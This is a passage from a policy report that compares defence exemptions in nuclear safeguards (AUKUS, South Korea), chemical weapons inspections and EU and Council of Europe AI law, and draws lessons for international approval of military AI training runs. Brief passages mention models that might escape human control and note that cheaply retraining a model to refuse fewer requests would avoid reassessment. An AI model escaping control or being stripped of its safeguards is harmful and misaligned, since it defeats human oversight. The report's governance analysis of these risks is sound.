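Australia and the IAEA must both agree to the arrangement, and the two suppliers, the United Kingdom and the United States, have something close to a veto. Before Australia concludes the arrangement, they must agree that it protects their secrets, does not unduly hamper the submarines and meets the highest non-proliferation standard.

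The Director General will then send the arrangement to the Board, which has 35 member states, for "appropriate action". The partners insist that nobody will bypass the Board, but Rauf points out that the Director General did not promise to seek its "approval" and that nobody has defined "appropriate action". Paragraph 14 does not require a vote, and Mayhew concludes that the Director General may consult the Board but does not have to. The Board will see the arrangement, which is more than the rules guarantee, but it may not be able to stop it.

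### South Korea

In October 2025, President Trump approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines after meeting President Lee Jae-myung, and announced that South Korea would build them in Philadelphia. The two governments soon included the plan in a joint fact sheet but still had to settle where the fuel would come from.

*李 정부 '핵추진잠수함' 청신호?* (이, 2026) describes what followed, relying largely on South Korea's foreign ministry. The government held high-level talks with the IAEA in December 2025. The agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, visited Seoul in April 2026 and later wrote to remind the government that it had to provide information about the programme. On 16 June, South Korean officials outlined their plan to the IAEA and said they intended to seek an Article 14 arrangement. 이 describes this as an exemption for military facilities, but Paragraph 14 suspends safeguards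 only on nuclear material in a military activity, not on whole facilities.

Grossi submitted his first report on the programme to the Board in November 2026. According to the ministry, he expressed satisfaction with South Korea's cooperation and confirmed that it had met its reporting duties. He also noted that the IAEA had concluded every year since 2007 that all of South Korea's nuclear material was in peaceful use. Earlier that month, he had welcomed the country's commitment to non-proliferation, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026). Technical talks will continue in 2027.

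South Korea's conduct so far does not settle whether the exemption will be safe. Rauf recalls that in 2004 the IAEA reported years of undeclared South Korean experiments with enriching uranium and separating plutonium, and called the failure to report them "a matter of serious concern". The experiments were small, and the country's record has since been good. But they are a reminder that a friendly government's intentions cannot replace inspection, since a submarine programme will outlast many governments.

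### The dispute at the IAEA

China has repeatedly put AUKUS on the Board's agenda. In a paper that the IAEA circulated for it in May 2025, China described the programme as "of a unique and unprecedented nature" because it involves transferring large amounts of weapons-grade uranium to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside safeguards. China also raised concerns about how Article 14 should be interpreted, given that nobody has used it before. China has an obvious strategic interest in stopping the submarines and, as a nuclear-weapon state, needs no such arrangement for its own, but neither fact makes its argument wrong.

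Rauf is a more independent critic who objects to Brazil's and South Korea's plans as well as Australia's. Rauf calls paragraph 14 a loophole and warns that each new arrangement will encourage other countries to seek one. Rauf wants all interested members to discuss the general principles openly and the IAEA to negotiate each country's details in private.

The three partners reply that the submarines are lawful and that critics are politicising technical work. In their June statement to the Board, *Agenda item 7* (Australian Embassy, Vienna, 2026), they argue that the drafters of the NPT foresaw naval propulsion and that the treaty permits transfers at any enrichment level. They also defend each state's right to negotiate with the IAEA in confidence. Kitsell (2025), in *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners*, objected on these grounds to intergovernmental discussions outside the Board.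 The partners promise that the IAEA will still be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material or misused declared facilities, and that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

The partners have the better legal case. Neither the NPT nor paragraph 14 limits enrichment, and the American navy was already using highly enriched fuel when governments negotiated both texts. Mayhew's archival research confirms that the negotiators discussed naval propulsion. Even Rauf's history suggests that they left the gap on purpose, though it has the effect of a loophole.

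The partners slightly overstate the point. Kitsell (2025), in *Nuclear safeguards*, describes Article 14 as supporting "the right of states" to use nuclear material in military activities that the treaty does not forbid, but Paragraph 14 refers to a state's "discretion", which the state can exercise only after making an arrangement with the IAEA. Rauf overstates the opposite case by writing that the fuel will be "completely outside" the IAEA's system of safeguards and accountability, because the state must still report the fuel's quantity and composition.

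The promise about technical objectives is harder to accept. Paragraph 14 suspends the inspections that the IAEA normally uses to detect diversion, so it does not guarantee that the promise will be kept. Whether Australia's arrangement can make up for the lost inspections depends on measures that the partners and the IAEA have not published. The sealed reactors and the search for undeclared plants make the promise credible for Australia, but they would provide much less assurance about a country that enriched its own uranium and refuelled its own submarines.

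According to Rauf, the partners first claimed that they would set the standard for everyone, then retreated after criticism, and the Director General has said that no arrangement will serve as a template. But Mayhew expects states to measure later arrangements against the first, even if the details differ considerably. South Korea is already seeking an arrangement under the same article as Australia. If the IAEA accepted limited access in Australia because the reactors arrived sealed, another government could ask for the same limits without offering sealed reactors.

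### A declared, measured and temporary exemption for AI

An AI treaty could exempt defence training runs in the same way. The government would declare that a run was military, report how much computing power it used, and accept ordinary review when the chips or the model returned to civilian use. This would be far better than an exemption that governments could use in secret, because other countries would know roughly how much military training was going on, and an undeclared run would be a clear breach.

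The AUKUS treaty has two other features worth copying. It bans transfers until the Article 14 arrangement is in place, and a similar rule for training would ban starting an exempt run until the terms are settled. It also lets suppliers demand their material back, which suggests a similar right for countries that export advanced chips.

Copying the limit on the IAEA's consent into dual-key approval would be a serious mistake. The limit is tolerable in nuclear safeguards because their purpose is to keep uranium out of bombs. Inspectors do not need to know what a submarine is for, as long as the uranium stays in its reactor. Under dual-key approval, the training run itself may be dangerous. If reviewers knew only that a military run would take 10^27 FLOP, they could not tell whether the resulting model might escape human control or whether the project had any plan to prevent that, and their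 consent would only confirm that they had been notified.

An AI exemption would also be harder to make temporary. When a submarine's fuel comes back, inspectors can in principle measure what is left, but a training run leaves behind a model that a government can copy and keep using after the chips return to civilian work. Review would therefore have to resume for the model as well as the chips, and cover any civilian model trained from the military one.

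The timescales differ even more. Australia and the IAEA have been negotiating for more than three and a half years over submarines that will not arrive until the 2030s, whereas a frontier training run may take about 100 days. No defence ministry would wait years for permission to start one. A treaty that copied paragraph 14 would therefore need standard terms from the start, including what inspectors may check and when the exemption ends. Paragraph 14 left those terms to be settled later, and the IAEA is still working them out more than 50 years later.

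## Chemical weapons inspections at military sites

Australia's submarine talks are about how much the IAEA may learn about a military activity it has no right to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997, goes much further. Its 193 members, including all five nuclear-weapon states, must admit foreign inspectors to military sites. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and they have watched the United States and Russia destroy tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. The treaty contains no defence exemption, although the United States later wrote one into its own law and India followed.

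### The same ban for every member

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids every member "under any circumstances" to develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Members must also destroy any they own, along with the factories that made them. These rules are in the treaty's opening articles, which India's National Authority for the convention reprints in *The Schedule*. No member has a special status like the one the NPT gives to five nuclear-weapon states.

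The ban on chemical weapons depends on purpose rather than on a list of forbidden substances, because industry needs many poisons. Phosgene, a gas that killed soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose.

Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and defence against chemical attack. Armed forces may use a toxic chemical if the use does not depend on its toxicity, as with some rocket fuels. Police may use tear gas against rioters, although armies may not use it as a method of warfare. The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998) also counts capital punishment as law enforcement.

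Some military work with poisons is therefore lawful, but it is still subject to inspection. A government laboratory, for example, may make small amounts of nerve agent to test protective equipment, as long as it declares the work and accepts inspection. By February 2004 the OPCW had inspected small facilities for the most dangerous chemicals 125 times, according to the Arms Control Association's *Recharging the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2004). An AI treaty could likewise allow governments to train military models without exempting the training from review.

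### Destroying the stockpiles

A new member has 30 days to declare where its chemical weapons are and how many it has. It must then give inspectors immediate access, and it may move the weapons only to a plant that will destroy them. The OPCW keeps inspectors at these plants continuously to watch the process through cameras and control screens and check the operator's records.

By early 2004 inspectors had made 220 visits to 34 storage sites, according to the Arms Control Association. They had also made nearly 300 visits to 61 former weapons factories in 11 countries, including China, Iran and Russia, and certified 40 of the factories as destroyed or converted to peaceful work.

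Eight countries declared stockpiles totalling 72,304 tonnes, of which Russia held 40,000. The treaty gave members until April 2007 to destroy them and allowed extensions to April 2012 at the latest. Russia, which was short of money for the work, finished in September 2017, five years after the final deadline. The United States was eleven years late. It destroyed its last weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, as India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention records. The other members let these two countries, the largest owners, continue past the deadline, and the OPCW verified the destruction of everything that members had declared.

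The inspections were often bad-tempered, especially in the United States. *Still Rudderless*, Smithson's 1999 account based partly on anonymous interviews, describes a dispute about tags, the tamper-proof markers that let inspectors track a particular shell or bomb until its destruction. US officials wanted inspectors to tag only two munitions in each storage building, and the two sides settled on three. The officials also refused to let inspectors weigh large containers of agent, citing safety. According to Smithson, they admitted privately that the weights would not match the US declaration, because some of the agent had evaporated and some containers had never been full.

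The OPCW consistently gave American hosts the lowest of its three grades for cooperation. Other governments noticed, and Russia and South Korea gave almost the same reasons as the Americans for limiting tags and samples. India objected to weighing equipment.

A more serious weakness is that inspectors can confirm the destruction of only those weapons that a government has declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and OPCW investigators later held its air force responsible for several chemical attacks. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed the Russian state. The treaty provides a much more forceful procedure for suspicions like these.

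### How a challenge inspection works

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, whether or not the other government has declared it. Article IX of the treaty, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives members this right, and an annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the details.

The accuser sends its request to the OPCW's Director-General and its Executive Council, a body of 41 member states. The request must name the country, describe the suspected breach and give the evidence for it. The accuser can withhold the exact location until shortly before the host must receive it, at least 12 hours before the inspectors land.

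The inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes within 12 hours to stop it, which it can do only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes. The accuser and the accused cannot take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and the inspection proceeds if nine of them abstain or vote against blocking it. A powerful country would find it very hard to collect 31 votes in 12 hours.

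Once they arrive, the host has to meet a series of deadlines:

| Latest time | What the host must have done |
|---|---|
| 12 hours after the team lands | Begun recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours | Accepted the boundary in the request or proposed another |
| 36 hours | Taken the team to the site |
| 108 hours | Let the team inside the boundary in the request |

The inspection itself may last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees. The longest normal timetable, from when the host is first notified to when the inspectors leave the site, is 12 + 108 + 84 = 204 hours, or eight and a half days. The host must open sites sooner if it has already declared them as weapons stores, weapons factories or certain chemical plants.

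Much of the delay allows the two sides to argue about the site's boundary. If they still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's version becomes final. This mainly gives the host more time, because its boundary must enclose the whole area in the request and it must still give access within that area. Meanwhile, inspectors can take air and soil samples around the edge and check departing lorries, but they may not search people or private cars.

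Inspections inside a military site follow managed access rules, which let the host hide unrelated secrets while inspectors try to answer a defined question. The host can put papers away, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit chemical analysis to whether particular substances are present, or ask inspectors to pick a sample of buildings instead of entering them all. In exceptional cases, it can allow only individual inspectors into part of the site.

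In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The host may take measures to protect national security, but may not use them to conceal a violation. The inspectors' final report also assesses how much access and cooperation they received, so it records obstruction even when they find no weapons.

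Several governments have tested these rules on their own sites. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises what Britain learned from trials at government facilities. The main lesson was that a host who prepared carefully could give inspectors some form of access to every building, however sensitive. Hosts who were too helpful made inspectors suspect that someone was steering them. The exercises Tucker reviewed used teams of only about ten people, and a large military base would probably need far more. The exercises were also rehearsals in which the host had no banned weapons to hide.

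### Why no member has used the procedure

No member had requested a challenge inspection by early 2004, according to the Arms Control Association, and no request has become public since. Yet members have made many accusations. For example, US intelligence officials told Congress that Iran had kept several thousand tonnes of chemical agents, and Cuba accused the United States of breaking the treaty at Guantanamo Bay.

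Tucker (2001), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, offers two likely reasons for American restraint over Iran. Washington may not have wanted to reveal its intelligence, or it may have feared that Iran would demand an inspection of an American site in return. Both are plausible because the treaty obliges the accuser to share the basis of its suspicion, and any member can just as easily request an inspection in retaliation.

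The accuser also risks embarrassment if the inspection is inconclusive. Tucker expected inspectors to find suspicious discrepancies more often than hidden shells. An inconclusive inspection would let the accused government claim that it had been cleared, and the accuser would have revealed some of its intelligence without proving its case.

By 2001 China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia were trying to make inspection requests harder by arguing that an accuser must first exhaust every form of consultation. The treaty's text does not support them, because it encourages members to consult first "whenever possible" but expressly preserves the right to request an inspection. Their position could still make a request politically harder. Tucker also warned that the procedure would become harder to use the longer it went unused, since the first accuser would face unusual scrutiny.

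A more favourable explanation is deterrence. The prospect of an inspection at 12 hours' notice may have persuaded some governments not to cheat, leaving no violations to inspect. This is difficult to test, because there would also be no requests if governments were too timid to make them.

Syria is a strong counterexample, at least for a government that was willing to use the weapons openly. After a chemical attack in Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States and its allies bombed Syrian targets within a week. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions their choice of one target. But the OPCW was already sending a fact-finding team to Douma, and no inspectors could have forced their way past Syrian troops. The countries best placed to make a request also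 no longer expected much from Syria's cooperation.

Fear of retaliation and reluctance to share intelligence probably explain most of the record, since they apply even to governments that strongly support the treaty. They would also apply to AI, where a government that suspected a rival of running a secret training project might well keep quiet to protect its sources or its own data centres.

### The American right to refuse

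The United States originally proposed challenge inspections. In 1984 Vice-President George Bush took a draft treaty to Geneva that would have allowed them anytime and anywhere, with no right of refusal. Smithson recalls that the proposal shocked other governments, which were used to checking arms agreements from a distance, with satellites and spies.

Fourteen years later, Congress gave the president a right of refusal in the law that put the treaty into effect. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the president may deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The president alone decides whether this exemption applies. It covers private plants as well as military bases, and its wording does not limit it to challenge inspections.

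The treaty does not allow reservations to its articles, so the United States could not have openly joined on these terms. Its domestic law does not reduce its obligations to other members. If a president turned inspectors away altogether, the United States would break the treaty, because managed access lets a host limit what inspectors see but not exclude them. However, the OPCW has no police force, and an American official at the gate would follow the president's instructions.

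A second provision bars inspectors from sending any sample to a laboratory outside the United States. The OPCW's portable instruments can identify only a restricted range of chemicals, a limit meant to protect trade secrets, so a full analysis may need a specialised laboratory. United Nations inspectors had used such analysis to prove that Iraq had put the nerve agent VX into weapons, which it had long denied. US officials suggested donating a mobile laboratory to the OPCW as a substitute, but Smithson doubted that other members would approve it, or trust an American laboratory's analysis of American samples.

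The law creates one more obstacle to inspections, though this one is easier to defend. If a site's owner withholds consent to a challenge inspection, the government must get a criminal search warrant, and a judge will want evidence that a violation has probably occurred. This may be compatible with the treaty, which lets hosts take account of constitutional limits on searches. But if the accusing country has kept its best evidence secret, the judge might not have enough to justify a warrant.

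Industry does not seem to have asked for the exemptions. American chemical companies supported the treaty throughout, according to Smithson. The Arms Control Association says that the companies, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies all considered the treaty's existing protections adequate. Tucker attributes the legislation to a deal between the Clinton administration and Senate leaders to get the treaty ratified. Some officials defended the right of refusal as standard wording that would protect the country from frivolous requests, and others said that no president would ever use it.

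Smithson rejected both defences. The Council can already block a frivolous request, and it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost of an abusive one. Senator Pete Domenici had warned that a power nobody intended to use would only encourage other countries to adopt it and make cheats harder to catch. Tucker judged the refusal power the most damaging of the exemptions, which also included a limit on how many chemical plants had to open for routine inspection. He suggested that President George W. Bush promise not to use the refusal power, so that the United States could demand an inspection elsewhere without inviting the same refusal.

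#### India's version

Domenici's warning proved correct in at least one case. India's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* lets the government deny an inspection of a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the inspection to be against national security or economic interests. This power covers fewer kinds of site than the American law does, but it adds economic grounds, which a government could interpret broadly. According to the text on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, the act also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. Most of the act took effect in July 2005.

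Other governments at least considered doing the same. Tucker reported in 2001 that Russia, like India, had taken steps to copy the American exemptions. By 2004, according to the Arms Control Association, China and even some American allies were threatening to follow. It is unclear whether any of them did. No government is known to have used such a power to turn inspectors away, so the damage so far has been more to the treaty's credibility than to particular inspections.

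The evidence that one powerful member's conduct affects the rest is firmer. The United States declared its relevant chemical plants three years late, which left European companies to host most of the early industrial inspections. Iran, which was also late, could point to the American example. In 1999 European governments refused to accept any more inspections until the Americans complied. They could apply this pressure because members had equal duties, so the Europeans could withhold something the Americans also owed.

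### From destroying weapons to approving training runs

The Convention shows that governments can agree to let foreigners into military sites quickly. Even the slowest challenge inspection would fit easily within a 100-day training run, so inspectors could arrive before it ended. The voting rule would also suit AI, because a state that wanted to keep inspectors out of a defence data centre would have to persuade most other governments instead of just declaring the site military.

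Managed access would need more adaptation. A host can switch off the computers at a chemical plant without hiding the nerve agent, but at a data centre inspectors would be there to examine the computers themselves. Checks at the boundary would also be weaker. A sarin production line is too large to leave in a private car, but a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would take up about two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Because a government could keep such a copy, inspectors could not confirm that a model had been destroyed in the way they can for a rocket.

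Approving a training run also requires a different kind of judgement from a chemical weapons inspection. Inspectors look for weapons that no member state may have, and a laboratory test can often settle whether they are present. A reviewer of a training run has to decide whether a project that may be lawful is safe enough to begin. Competent reviewers could disagree about the same safety case, and a government whose project they refused could accuse them of acting for its rivals. Challenge inspections would therefore be more useful for finding undeclared runs, or for checking that an approved run met its conditions, than for deciding whether to approve one.

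The military stakes are also different. Congress ordered the destruction of the older American chemical weapons in 1985, and in 1991 President George Bush promised to give up their use entirely once the treaty took effect. American commanders thought protective equipment and overwhelming conventional force would deter a chemical attack well enough. By contrast, governments are racing to acquire frontier AI. If the United States wanted a right to refuse inspections under a treaty that banned weapons it was already destroying, it would probably want one even more for a military AI project it considered vital.

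## The defence exclusions in European AI law

Binding AI law already excludes military work. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for defence or national security, and the AI convention drawn up by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, excludes national defence altogether. These exclusions leave armies freer than the Chemical Weapons Convention does, since it requires them to declare their work with poisons and admit inspectors. But European courts can reject a government's claim to be protecting national security, and their record gives some idea of how well outsiders can police a defence exemption.

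### What the AI Act covers and what it leaves out

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. It mainly regulates products. It bans a few uses of AI, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems such as those used in policing, and imposes duties on suppliers of general-purpose models. A model here is the trained set of parameters, and a system is a usable product built on one, such as a chatbot.

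For the largest models, the Act has a weak version of the international key. A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks and guard against theft. The Commission supervises these duties itself and does not answer to any single government. However, companies do not need its consent to start training. The text published by the Council of the EU exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market.

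Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems that someone sells, puts into service or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of organisation is involved, so a private contractor benefits as much as an army does. The exclusion also covers a system run outside the EU if people inside the EU use its output only for these purposes, as when an American targeting system sends results to a headquarters in Germany. The article does not affect member states' powers over national security. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, changed other parts of Article 2 but not paragraph 3.

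Recital 24, an explanatory passage that guides courts but does not bind them, clarifies what "exclusively" means. A system that a supplier offers for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act. A military system comes under the Act if someone uses it, even temporarily, for any other purpose, including police work. But an army that adopts a civilian system does not have to comply with the Act when using it.

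### Three cases

The table applies these rules to three cases.

| Case | The system | The general-purpose model inside it |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only for an army | Outside the Act | Unclear, probably outside |
| A commercial model with a military version | Civilian version inside, military version outside | Original inside, retrained version unclear |
| A military model later sold to civilians | Inside from the first civilian use | Inside once someone supplies it on the EU market for civilian use |

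If a company trains a large language model under contract for a European army, which uses it to plan operations, the planning system is outside the Act. The model's status is less clear, because Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, whereas the research exclusions in the same article mention both systems and models. On a literal reading, the Act covers military models. The company would then have to notify the Commission, since selling a model to an army is a commercial supply. A ministry that trained the model itself would have a better case for staying outside the Act, because the duties for models begin with supply on the EU market. Even that is not certain, because another recital treats a model as supplied if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, with an exception for some purely internal uses.

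The literal reading would probably fail in court. It would be odd to exempt a military system from the Act while regulating the model inside it, and the protection for national security powers is not limited to systems. The wording may be an oversight. The Commission's 2021 proposal already had a military exclusion but no rules for general-purpose models, which lawmakers added later.

A commercial model with a military version, such as ChatGPT Mil, is easier to deal with at first. The Act covers the original model because the public uses it, but does not cover a separate product for the army. If the company sold the same product to both, it would have to comply. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a company that offers facial recognition or similar technology for both policing and national security. The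 company must follow the Act, but an intelligence agency does not have to when it uses the technology to gather intelligence.

It is unclear whether a developer that retrains its own model for military use must assess the new version's risks. Under separate Commission guidelines published in July 2025, further training by the original developer counts as part of the same model's life, so the duty to assess risks might extend to the military version, but Article 2(3) might then remove it. If the army does the retraining, those guidelines would normally treat it as the maker of a new model only if it used more than a third of the original run's computation. For a model of Grok 4's size, that is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Training a model to refuse fewer requests would take far less, so nobody would have to assess the army's version again.

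When a military AI system moves to civilian use, the Act makes the new user responsible for compliance. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, expect such a system would probably count as high-risk, and ask what guarantees compliance. A police force that bought a military system to watch crowds would need records of the system's training data and testing, which the supplier might have classified or never made. The July 2026 amendments postponed most of the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. Until those requirements apply, the police force would have to obey the Act's bans but few of its other rules.

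The supplier of a general-purpose model would face separate duties when it put the model on the civilian market. By then the training run would be over, and the army might have been using the model for years. That timing is reasonable for a law that protects consumers from bad products, but it is too late for dual-key approval of the training run.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on AI on 17 May 2024, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike the White House Accord, it mainly addresses governments. Each member must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, so it could cover a civilian model trained by a state laboratory. Members must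 also address the risks from other private companies' AI, but they have more choice about how.

Article 3 treats national defence and national security differently. The convention does not cover national defence at all. The negotiators had little choice, because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 keeps the organisation out of defence. For national security, a country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law, including human rights law, and its own democratic institutions. A December 2023 draft, which Constantino and van der Linden discuss, limited this exemption to "essential" interests. The adopted text dropped the word, which made it easier for a government to bring an activity within the exemption.

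The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most training runs would therefore fall outside the convention even if they had nothing to do with defence.

The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. By October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. That ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU isn't a Council of Europe member. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act,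 so the Act's military exclusion presumably carries over too.

### Who decides what national security is

Under the EU's founding treaty, national security "remains the sole responsibility" of the member states. Several governments took this to mean that EU law did not apply whenever they invoked national security. On 6 October 2020 the EU Court of Justice rejected that view in two judgments about communications data.

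In one case, the campaign group Privacy International challenged British intelligence agencies for collecting phone and internet records in bulk from telecoms companies. In the other, La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, challenged rules that made companies keep such records on all their customers. The Court accepted that states define their own essential security interests. But it held that a national measure's security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable", and the Commission's 2025 guidelines repeat those words.

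EU privacy rules applied because the British and French laws required companies to store records or hand them over. The rules would not have applied if the states had intercepted communications directly, without imposing duties on companies. If courts extended this reasoning to AI, a government that ordered a company to train a model would be under EU law, while a government that trained one in its own laboratory, where dual-key approval matters more, might not be.

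The European Court of Human Rights, which belongs to the Council of Europe, has partly filled this gap. In 2021 it found that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because a minister had authorised it instead of a body independent of the executive. The court therefore required something close to an independent home key for secret state work, although it did so to protect people's rights rather than to make a technology safe.

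The Court of Justice did not deny that the governments had real security needs. A state could still make companies keep everyone's records if it faced a serious, genuine threat that was present or foreseeable. This test left governments a good deal of freedom, but they had to limit the order in time and justify it to a court or independent body that could review it with binding effect.

EU law lets states depart from its market rules to protect essential security interests connected with arms. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that Italy could not use this exception to buy Agusta helicopters without competition, because their civilian use was certain and their military use only possible. In 2012, in a case about a turntable the Finnish military had bought for electronic warfare measurements, the Court ruled that equipment with largely similar civilian uses qualified only if it had been specially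 designed or adapted for military purposes. A general-purpose model trained in the ordinary way would have difficulty passing that test, whoever had paid for it.

#### Whether courts can review the AI Act's exclusion

An analysis on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, raises the possibility that a future ruling will bring the AI Act into line with the Court's case law. IViR's abstract of the analysis, *The AI Act National Security Exception*, describes the exclusion as contrary to that case law. This is probably too strong. The Court was interpreting privacy law, and lawmakers may give another law a narrower scope. They also excluded military work regardless of who does it, which removed the distinction between states and companies that the 2020 judgments relied on. Constantino and van der Linden argue more safely that the EU treaty did not oblige lawmakers to exempt national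 security.

Governments do not have sole authority to decide whether the exclusion applies, because courts could still decide whether a particular use was really for national security. The Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for example against terrorism. It has held that road safety and the administration of justice do not qualify.

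But courts can rule on the exclusion only if somebody brings a case, and the AI Act has no procedure for claiming it, so a developer that relies on it need not tell anyone. The supplier also defines a system's "intended purpose" in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Privacy International sued only in 2015, after the British programme had become public, partly through a parliamentary committee's report, and the Court ruled five years later. A 100-day training run would be over long before judges could decide whether it was exempt.

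Judges outside the EU have had less success with powerful states. World Trade Organization rules let a country restrict trade when it "considers" this necessary for its essential security. In 2019 a WTO panel held that it could check whether there was a genuine emergency in international relations, though it left Russia wide discretion over how to respond and ruled in Russia's favour. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States replied that the WTO had no authority to review its judgment on security, and kept the tariffs. EU judgments carry more weight because national courts apply them and the EU's top court can fine member states that defy them. An international AI body would initially lack both national courts to apply its rulings and the power to fine states that defied them.

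### The case for the exclusions and the case against

*Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the governments' reasons for the exclusions. It cites the treaty's reservation of national security to member states, and the operational needs and national rules specific to national security work. It also describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for AI used in lethal force and for other military AI.

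National rules can adequately substitute for the AI Act. Constantino and van der Linden describe a 2017 Dutch law that already requires the country's intelligence service to use accurate data and trustworthy algorithms, so the Act might add little there. They worry more about countries whose intelligence services have a poor record, where the exclusion leaves no comparable rules.

International law is a weaker substitute. The laws of war govern how armies fight, and tribunals usually enforce them years after the event, if at all. One treaty, the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. But each state conducts its own review, which covers how the weapon would be used and not whether a model might escape human control during training.

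Civil society groups have focused on what the exclusion covers. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) complained that an earlier draft did not make clear whether companies could claim the exclusion for systems they developed on their own initiative in the hope of selling them to governments. The adopted wording suggests that they can, because the exclusion depends on a system's purpose, not on a government contract. Human rights groups have also feared that police forces would use the national security label to avoid the Act's bans, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act*. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by treating law enforcement as covered by the Act, along with the EU's police and border agencies, Europol and Frontex. However, the guidelines are not binding.

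Another worry is that companies will move technology between the military and civilian markets. The political scientist Justinas Lingevičius, in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, warns that the line between military and civilian AI is "increasingly blurred" and notes that some European firms supply both armies and police. Greene (2024), in *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe*, has the opposite concern, that the law could hold back military innovation even though it avoids regulating armies directly, because the technology has both military and civilian uses. Both could be right, since a company that sells one product to everyone must meet the civilian rules, which gives it a reason to build a separate military version that doesn't have to.

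The word "exclusively" makes this exclusion narrower than a blanket exemption for defence ministries. An approval treaty that used the same test would still cover a mixed project such as the Genesis Mission. But the test suits products better than training runs. When a product goes on sale, a regulator can look at who is buying it and what for. Before a training run, the regulator can judge only by the stated purpose, and a civilian-only international agency would have the same problem. A government could declare a run exclusively military and release a civilian version a year later, without any foreign reviewer having seen the run.

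## A civilian-only AI agency on the model of civil aviation

An international AI agency could exclude military work from the start, as European AI law does. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes such an agency. Its main models are the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that sets safety standards for civil flying, and similar bodies for shipping and money laundering. ICAO has no general authority over military aircraft, yet air travel has become very safe. Whether the same division would work for AI depends on how much of the danger comes from civilian projects, and on whether that danger would stay in them or move to military ones.

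### How certification would work

The proposed International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies or projects. Governments would first agree on minimum standards, probably starting with threats to public safety, where their interests overlap most. Each country would then write the standards into its own law and appoint a regulator. The organization would examine the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it, and certify the country if both were good enough. A country without enough experts could ask the organization to monitor its companies directly, but would still impose any penalties itself.

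Trade restrictions would give governments a reason to take part. Certified countries could refuse to sell advanced chips to an uncertified country and ban imports of goods made with its AI at any point in the supply chain. Trager and colleagues suggest making these restrictions a condition of certification. Governments often leave it to one another to punish a rule-breaker, because punishment also hurts the country imposing it. If every certified country already had the restrictions in its law, governments would have to act together to spare an offender. The risk is that a country with a very large market might leave and others might follow.

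Under one version of the standards, national regulators would license models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. They would also license the companies that train these models and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would describe their data, training procedure and hardware before training starts. Trager and colleagues expect the FLOP threshold to change as algorithms improve.

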